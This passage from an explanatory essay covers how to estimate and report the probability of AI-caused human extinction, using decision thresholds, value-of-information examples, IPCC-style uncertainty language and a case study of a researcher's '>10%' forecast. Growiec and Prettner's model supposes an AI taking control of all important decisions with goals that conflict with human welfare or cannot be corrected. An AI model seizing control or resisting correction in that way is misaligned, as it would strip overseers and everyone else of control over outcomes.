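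Some investments, such as training government experts and learning to evaluate AI systems, would be useful whether such AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Other policies make sense only under particular assumptions. For example, waiting to see how AI affects workers before helping them makes sense only if change is slow. Sarma and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance on events that would lead officials to reconsider, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own or automating more than half of AI research.

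They advise planners to concentrate on scenarios that are plausible, consequential and challenging. It is hard to judge whether a scenario is plausible without at least a rough idea of its probability, so planners would still be weighing scenarios partly by probability. They also acknowledge that people could use the serious consequences of being unprepared to justify almost any amount of spending on safety. To limit this, planners have to say how improbable a scenario must be before they stop preparing for it.

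### Starting with the decision

Aryeh Englander, who studied how to estimate such risks for his PhD, proposes in *High level overview on how to go about estimating p(doom)* that analysts first ask at which probabilities of catastrophe the decision would change. They would then use experts, models and data to find a rough range for the probability. People usually estimate the probability first and then ask what to do about it. With Englander's method, if the decision is the same for any probability between 10% and 90%, and all plausible estimates lie between those figures, analysts don't need to narrow the range further.

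If the range includes a threshold, they ask whether more analysis is worth doing. If it is, they divide the problem into smaller questions, such as the six steps in Carlsmith's report, and put each one to the experts who know most about it. They repeat the test for every smaller question and drop those that couldn't change the decision.

This order could save a lot of work, but only if the range reflects the actual uncertainty. An average of expert opinions may hide their disagreement, and a range that allows for errors in the model can be wide enough to include most thresholds. Englander also says it is hard to decide where to set the thresholds.

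In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) calculate how high the risk of extinction from transformative AI could be before a planner who cares about everyone's welfare would rather do without the technology. They don't forecast the risk itself. By transformative AI, they mean AI that does every economically valuable task better than people.

In the world without an AI takeover, consumption grows by 1.75% a year and AI poses no risk of extinction. In the other world, AI takes over all important decisions. Everyone dies at once with probability *p*, and otherwise consumption grows much faster for ever. Write *W*<sub>0</sub> for the total welfare of the slower future and *W*<sub>A</sub> for that of the faster one. The planner is indifferent when *W*<sub>0</sub> equals (1 − *p*)*W*<sub>A</sub>, so the highest risk she would accept is

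$$p^*=1-\frac{W_0}{W_A}=\frac{W_A-W_0}{W_A}$$

This threshold is the same as the safeguard's. A planner who refuses AI gives up the extra welfare from faster growth, *C*, and avoids a possible loss, *L*, equal to the whole welfare of the faster future.

The result depends on θ, which measures the planner's aversion to risk. At θ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. Above 1, extra consumption loses value so quickly that welfare stays below a fixed limit, however rich people become. The table gives the highest acceptable risk of extinction for a planner who discounts future welfare by 3% a year.

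| Yearly growth with AI | θ = 1 | θ = 1.5 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.7% | 0.11% | 0.0005% |
| 10% | 19.5% | 0.18% | 0.0009% |
| 30% | 45.4% | 0.28% | 0.0012% |
| 40% | 52.9% | 0.30% | 0.0012% |

(In their text, Growiec and Prettner give 0.0028% for 30% growth and θ = 1.5, but the entry in their table is the proportion 0.0028, which is 0.28%.)

Faster growth makes the planner accept more risk, but risk aversion (θ) matters far more. At θ = 1.5, raising growth from 5% to 40% a year increases the acceptable risk less than threefold. At 30% growth, raising θ from 1 to 2 reduces the acceptable risk from almost one in two to about 1 in 87,000. Growiec and Prettner prefer values of θ above 1, which most studies of individual behaviour support, but they warn that these studies may not show how much risk of extinction humanity should accept.

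Greater patience can raise or lower the risk a planner would accept. At 30% growth and θ = 1, a planner who discounts the future by 5% a year would accept a 34% risk, and one who discounts it by only 0.2% would accept 88%. At θ = 1.5, the same increase in patience lowers the acceptable risk from 0.28% to 0.08%. When welfare has no upper limit, as at θ = 1, the advantage of faster growth keeps increasing, and a patient planner gives more weight to the distant years in which it is largest. When welfare has an upper limit, as at θ = 1.5, the slower economy eventually catches up in welfare, so a patient planner will accept less risk to the whole future in exchange for a temporary gain.

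The thresholds also depend on how far people are above subsistence, because the model sets welfare to zero both at subsistence and at death. The table's figures imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times the subsistence level. At θ = 1.5, people would already have more than 99% of the welfare they could ever have, so faster growth could hardly improve their lives. If consumption were 50 times the subsistence level, the acceptable risk at 30% growth would be about 8.8% instead of 0.28%. This sensitivity is a good reason not to treat 0.28% as a safety standard, though it doesn't undermine the method.

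Such thresholds can still show what people disagree about. Suppose the risk of extinction is between 1% and 20%. At 30% growth, a planner with θ = 1.5 should refuse the technology at any risk in that range, and one with θ = 1 should accept it. A better estimate within that range wouldn't change either decision, so it wouldn't resolve their disagreement.

### What is worth finding out

The value of information is how much better a decision maker expects to do if she can learn something before she decides. In a version of the earlier example, the government can buy only the full safeguard, for 8 billion dollars, and two equally plausible theories imply a 1% and a 20% risk of catastrophe. The average is 10.5%, so a government that has to decide now should buy the safeguard.

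If a study could establish which theory is right, the government would buy the safeguard only in the 20% case. It would then have an even chance of paying 8 billion dollars or accepting an expected loss of 1 billion, which averages 4.5 billion. The study is therefore worth up to 3.5 billion, the difference between that average and the 8 billion the government would pay without it.

A less reliable study is worth less. If it identifies the right theory 80% of the time, a reassuring result lowers the estimated risk to 4.8%, and the study is worth 1.6 billion dollars. If it is right 60% of the time, a reassuring result lowers the estimate only to 8.6%, and the government would still buy the safeguard, so the study is worthless for this decision. A perfect study that could show only whether the risk is 10% or 11% would be worthless for the same reason.

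Learning about a parameter can be valuable even if it doesn't change the overall odds. Suppose a catastrophe has a 20% probability and is equally likely to come from an accident or a deliberate attack. The government can buy a separate safeguard against each for 8 billion dollars. Without knowing the cause, it does best to buy both, paying 16 billion to prevent an expected loss of 20 billion. If researchers could tell it which cause to worry about, it would need only one safeguard and save 8 billion, even though the probability of catastrophe without a safeguard would still be 20%. By contrast, it would gain nothing from learning whether that probability is 18% or 22%, because it would buy both safeguards in either case.

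Sarma and colleagues write that officials learn little from a 20% forecast about whether a policy would change that figure. They recommend conditional forecasts, which estimate what would happen under different policies.

Growiec and Prettner's model of AI risk has four uncertainties: whether transformative AI arrives, whether it takes control, whether its goals conflict with human welfare from the beginning, and, if they don't, whether they come to do so later because the AI can't correct them. Two of the sets of illustrative probabilities that Growiec and Prettner give lead to almost the same risk.

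| Probability | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI arrives | 50% | 100% |
| It takes control | 50% | 30% |
| Its goals are wrong from the beginning | 50% | 30% |
| Its goals start out right but it can't correct them | 50% | 50% |
| Overall risk | 19% | 20% |
| Overall risk if its goals always start out right | 12.5% | 15% |
| Overall risk if it can always correct goals that start out right | 12.5% | 9% |

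With the first set, a funder has no reason to prefer research on giving AI the right goals over research on keeping those goals correctable. With the second set, fully succeeding at keeping the goals correctable would lower the risk by 10.5 percentage points, compared with 4.5 for fully succeeding at getting them right at the start. The funder could learn which research to support by studying the individual steps, but not by estimating whether the overall risk is 19% or 20%. Growiec and Prettner knew of no survey that had asked experts for probabilities of these four steps.

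## How forecasters should report the results

Readers who see only Growiec and Prettner's overall risk of 19% or 20% can't tell which steps contribute most to it. Forecasters therefore have to publish enough of their working to show what a figure refers to, where it came from and what would change it.

### What a reader needs

| What to report | What a reader may get wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Definition of the outcome | Mistaking a forecast of lost human control for a forecast of human deaths |
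| Time horizon | Comparing a risk by 2100 with a risk over all time |
| Policy assumptions | Mistaking a warning about inaction for a prediction |
| Parameter distributions and their sources | Mistaking a guess for a measurement |
| Spread across defensible alternatives | Believing that the second digit means something |
| Parameter values that reverse the result | Arguing about an input that makes no difference to the conclusion |
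| Omitted causes | Assuming that the modeller considered a danger and found it small |
| Model-implied or all things considered | Betting on a number that its author wouldn't bet on |

Even "extinction" needs a definition. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish a population that can no longer reproduce from one that has died out. If a disaster in 2090 left everyone infertile, the last people might die in the 2180s, so forecasters should say whether their odds of extinction by 2100 include that case.

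The time horizon can change the probability of extinction a lot. When both yearly rates in the two-rate model are log-uniform between 0.01% and 10%, that probability is 50% with no deadline. Over the first century it is about 33%, with another 33% for secure prosperity and 34% for neither. A newspaper that printed the 50% beside a survey's estimate for 2100 would be comparing probabilities over different periods.

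Policy assumptions matter because officials use forecasts to choose policies. Suppose a forecaster's 10% risk estimate already assumes that governments will pass a safety law. An official who lowers the estimate to account for the law counts its benefit twice. A forecast can also lead people to change the outcome. If a forecast of 20% frightens governments into acting and nothing terrible happens, the forecaster may still have been right about the danger of doing nothing. But she can claim this only if she said at the time that the 20% assumed no action.

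Forecasters can help readers by saying whether each parameter distribution came from measurements, a survey of experts or the modeller's own guess. Readers can then replace the inputs they find least convincing.

Readers need to know the values at which a decision would reverse, such as the 8% threshold for the safeguard, as well as the spread of the results. Whether the uncertainty could change the decision depends on whether the spread includes one of these values, not just on how wide it is.

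### Two reports of the same model

Here is a poor report of the two-rate model:

> Extinction has a 50% probability.

A good one might read:

> Suppose civilisation ends either in extinction or in permanently secure prosperity, and each has a constant yearly rate. If both rates are log-uniform between 0.01% and 10%, the probability that extinction comes first is 50%. Nobody has measured either rate, and the modeller chose these ranges for illustration. Lowering the range for the extinction rate to between 0.001% and 1% gives 25%. Keeping the original range but treating all extinction rates within it as equally probable gives 80%. The range from 25% to 80% is not a confidence interval, and other reasonable assumptions give results outside it. Extinction is the more probable ending whenever its rate is higher than prosperity's. None of these figures is the probability of extinction by a particular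 date. The model leaves out collapses followed by recovery, permanent stagnation, the loss of prosperity once achieved, and changes in the rates as technology and policy change. The figures describe the model and are not anyone's overall estimate of the risk.

Forecasters need to say that the range from 25% to 80% is not a confidence interval, because readers are used to ranges that are. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated samples, whereas the 25% and 80% come from three sets of assumptions someone chose. The six distributions for the extinction rate that we looked at earlier gave results from 9% to 80%, so a modeller could report a narrower range by leaving some out. She can guard against this by choosing the alternatives before she runs the model and publishing all the results.

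The poor report also turns a calculation into a claim about the world, which Lo and Zhao warned readers not to do with their own percentages. A modeller who wants to make such a claim should do so separately. For example, if she has 30% confidence in the model and thinks the risk is 10% if the model is wrong, she can add that her overall probability is 22%. Readers can then see that she doesn't believe the 50%.

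Most people will see only one sentence of a full report, so forecasters should put the condition in the same sentence as the number. "If both rates are log-uniform between 0.01% and 10%, the probability is 50%" is clumsy, but an editor who shortens it will have to notice the condition.

### Likelihood and confidence

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has to summarise thousands of studies of very uneven quality. It uses one scale for how likely a finding is and another for how good the evidence is. The main terms on the likelihood scale have fixed meanings.

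| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99% to 100% |
| Very likely | 90% to 100% |
| Likely | 66% to 100% |
| About as likely as not | 33% to 66% |
| Unlikely | 0% to 33% |
| Very unlikely | 0% to 10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0% to 1% |

Confidence has five levels, from very low to very high. It depends on the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence and on how much experts agree. It is not a probability, so "medium confidence" doesn't mean a 50% chance of being right.

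The 2021 estimate of the warming from doubled carbon dioxide shows why the panel needs both its likelihood scale and its confidence scale. The panel gave a "very likely" range of 2°C to 5°C, with high confidence in the lower end but only medium confidence in the upper end. A reader who saw only the range would think the evidence against 5.5°C was as strong as the evidence against 1.5°C.

Forecasters should still put numbers beside the words. In a 2014 study, David Budescu and colleagues asked people in 24 countries to interpret sentences from the panel's reports. Readers tended to take the words to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended, and printing the numerical ranges next to the words reduced the error.

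The two scales are harder to apply to human extinction. The likelihood scale is too coarse at the bottom, since "exceptionally unlikely" covers both 1% and one in a million. With 8 billion people alive, those probabilities imply 80 million and 8,000 expected deaths. The scale is too fine for the two-rate model, whose results of 25%, 50% and 80% would be labeled "unlikely", "about as likely as not" and "likely", so the term would depend on which assumptions were chosen.

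The label "very low confidence" raises a more serious difficulty. If a forecaster writes "extinction has a 50% probability (very low confidence)", it isn't obvious what a reader should do with that. If 50% is her degree of belief, she should bet at even odds however weak her evidence is, and if she wouldn't, she shouldn't write 50%. The label also can't help readers choose between forecasts of 2% and 20% when it applies to both, and some readers may take "low confidence" to mean that the danger is small.

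Under the panel's guidance, authors should describe the evidence and the disagreement instead of giving a probability when evidence is limited and experts disagree. They can also give just a range, an order of magnitude or the direction of a change. They should present low-confidence findings only for areas of major concern, and explain why they are including them.

The 2021 report did this for sea level. It gave a likely rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100 under very high emissions. It added, with low confidence, that a rise approaching 2 metres could not be ruled out because scientists understand the collapse of ice sheets poorly. Someone designing a flood barrier needs to know that a rise that large is possible, even without a probability for it.

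A forecaster of extinction could follow this example by stating her confidence in each finding separately. She might be highly confident that natural disasters are very unlikely to kill everyone this century. If she accepts the two-rate model, she might also be highly confident that halving the extinction rate is better than raising the prosperity rate by a third. For the overall probability of extinction, she could say that the evidence is limited and experts disagree, and then give the range of estimates. This seems more useful than giving one figure and labeling it unreliable, though a government would still have to judge whether the risk is above or below its threshold.

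### How readers respond to uncertainty

Experts often worry that people will stop trusting them if they admit how little they know. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 participants and a field experiment with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website.

In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Another group also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third saw the estimate and a sentence saying it was uncertain and "could be somewhat higher or lower". On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.5 for the estimate alone, 4.3 with the range and 3.5 with the sentence. The difference between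 the first two was not statistically significant.

Across all four online experiments, adding a range lowered trust in the number by about 0.15 standard deviations, and stating the uncertainty explicitly in words lowered it by 0.55. The range had almost no effect on trust in the people who produced the number. Participants' views on immigration affected how much they trusted migration statistics, but not how they reacted to the uncertainty. On the BBC website, readers who saw that unemployment was "between 3.7% and 4.1%" thought the figure less certain than readers who saw only 3.9%, but trusted it about as much.

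Van der Bles and colleagues found that calling a number "estimated" did not make people think it was any less certain, so writing "an estimated 50%" for the odds of extinction probably won't convey uncertainty. Halving or doubling the width of a range also made no clear difference to how uncertain people thought the number was. Readers who see "25% to 80%" may notice that there is a range without noticing how wide it is.

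These were official statistics about the present, which people could in principle check. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic (*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, 2023). Participants read that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Adding "range between 10% and 34%" lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points out of seven, and adding a verbal statement of uncertainty lowered it by 0.26. Only the verbal statement lowered trust in the source, and the drop was slight.

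In a second study, 2,309 people in Britain read about daily COVID-19 deaths, either in the past week or in the week ahead. The forecast was 591 deaths a day, with a range of 371 to 1,081. When the number came with a range or with no comment, people thought the forecast was less certain than the past week's figure. But the range didn't significantly lower their trust in either number. The verbal statement again lowered trust in the number, though not in the source.

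The evidence isn't entirely consistent. Kerr and colleagues cite a study in which people who saw a range for future COVID-19 deaths trusted scientists less than people who saw a single number. More recently, *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty* reported parallel trials in Norway and the United States. Showing a margin of error lowered perceived trustworthiness in one version of the Norwegian trial, but the effect in the American trial was smaller and not statistically significant.

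No one in these experiments saw a forecast for an event that has never happened, and a week is a very short horizon. Extinction estimates also involve disagreement among experts, which people seem to dislike more than numerical uncertainty. Gretton and Mastroianni (2025), in *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, distinguish the two and report that audiences often react badly to disagreement. They also describe an experiment in which a vaccine turned out to work less well than a government representative had said. Trust fell less among people who had originally heard that the vaccine's effectiveness was uncertain.

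Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2021) ran the closest test of confidence labels in *The effects of quality of evidence communication*. They showed 2,140 Americans an infographic about whether eye protection reduces the spread of COVID-19. Some versions labeled the evidence high quality, some labeled it low quality, and some had no label. People who saw the "low" label trusted the information less and thought eye protection less effective. People who saw no label reacted much like those who saw the "high" label.

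This result suggests that readers will assume an extinction estimate is well supported unless a label tells them how good the evidence is. A forecaster who adds that label should expect to lose some trust, but that isn't a reason to leave it out, because readers should trust an estimate less when the evidence for it is poor.

### Hubinger's 10%

A social media post in September 2026 showed how easily the details of a forecast get lost. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned on 8 September and accused the industry of gambling with people's lives. The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote on X that AI could kill all humans, adding, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*). He also wrote that the company had no plan yet for aligning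 superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

For a short post, this was fairly clear. Hubinger named the outcome and the period and said the view was his own. But he didn't state his assumptions about policy or explain how he arrived at 10%, and "more than 10%" has no upper limit.

Some journalists reported the claim accurately. Financial Express explained that it was Hubinger's personal assessment, not an official Anthropic forecast, and that he had later called the risk from current models low. Others changed the claim, as in the headline *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026), which gave Hubinger's lower limit as a point estimate and left out "personally". The article's summary added that the 10% applied "without proper safeguards", a condition that was not in the sentence Hubinger posted.

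Some reports also changed the date. Hubinger's forecast covered the decade from September 2026, which ends in 2036. A partly humorous column in The Irish Times gave it as more than 10% by 2030 and attributed it to a "whistleblower", a description that fits Coxon better than Hubinger. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted Hubinger correctly but wrote "by 2030" a few paragraphs later.

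Changing the date makes a large difference. At a constant yearly rate, a 10% risk over ten years is about a 4% risk by the end of 2030, while a 10% risk by the end of 2030 would mean about 22% over the decade. If Hubinger expects most of the danger to come from more capable systems in the 2030s, the new date distorts his view even more.

Amanda Shendruk, who writes a newsletter about data, calls Hubinger's number "a hunch with a percent sign". She argues that nobody measured or calculated anything, so readers are being asked to trust Hubinger's reputation instead of a method. Averaging many such hunches, she says, gives another hunch. She also thinks talk of extinction distracts people from harm AI is already doing, such as fraud with faked videos.

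She is right that the 10% is not a statistic. Hubinger didn't present it as one, but a percentage looks the same whether it comes from a million insurance claims or from one person's intuition, and the word "personally" is easy to leave out. Her point about distraction could be a good reason to give the forecast less space in newspapers, but it has no bearing on whether the risk is 10%.

Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, told The Irish Times that predictions are guesses rather than facts and that our wishes influence them. In her book about prediction, she compares the 30.5% probability that a group of nine forecasters gave to an AI catastrophe killing most of humanity by 2200 with the 0.38% that the superforecasters gave to extinction by 2100. She concludes that estimates vary so widely "because we are clueless".

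The comparison is weaker than it looks because the two groups answered questions about different outcomes, with dates a century apart. That probably doesn't explain an eightyfold difference, so Véliz's main point still holds. But she also writes that the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth. If she has grounds for this, we aren't completely clueless, and it would help to know what they are.

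Véliz also argues that frightening forecasts can increase the danger, because fear may paralyse people or lead them to hand power to whoever promises safety. That could happen, though fear has also led people to demand regulation. The risk is a reason for forecasters to state which policies their odds assume. A forecast of "more than 10% unless governments act" gives people something to do, so it is less likely to cause despair than "more than 10% whatever anyone does".

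Other critics asked for the reasoning behind the number. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning, said in a CNN report carried by Scripps News that appeals to an unimaginably clever AI may be good enough for a debate, but that legislation needs a chain of physical evidence and measurable consequences. Hubinger's post couldn't have contained one. A forecaster who wants governments to act on her number should publish such a chain, with a probability for each step.

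### False precision and vague words

If Hubinger had written only that AI could kill everyone, he would have avoided these objections to his number but told readers less about what he believes. Shendruk lists Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as putting the risk above 0%, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as putting it above 95%. Both could agree that AI "could" kill everyone, and readers wouldn't learn how much the two might disagree.

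Intelligence analysts discovered the same problem in 1951, when an American estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. He then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

False precision misleads readers in a different way, because someone who sees "9.65%" will reasonably assume that 9% and 10% are wrong. Rounding to 10% removes the unjustified digits, but the figure can still look like a measurement. Forecasters can address this by publishing the inputs and the spread, so that readers can see how little supports the figure. They can't fix a vague phrase in a similar way, because readers can't tell from "serious possibility" whether the author meant 20% or 80%. This seems a good reason to prefer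 numbers, provided that forecasters also state the conditions they depend on.

Even a one-sentence forecast can include the most important conditions. Hubinger might have written, "My own guess, not a calculation, is a 10% to 30% chance that AI will have killed everyone by September 2036 if governments do no more than now." (The 30% and the policy assumption are invented; he gave neither.) This would still be a hunch, but a journalist would be less likely to move the date to 2030 or invent a condition about safeguards. A forecaster who would be equally comfortable writing 1% or 50% should say so, because a single number in between would suggest she had a reason for choosing it.
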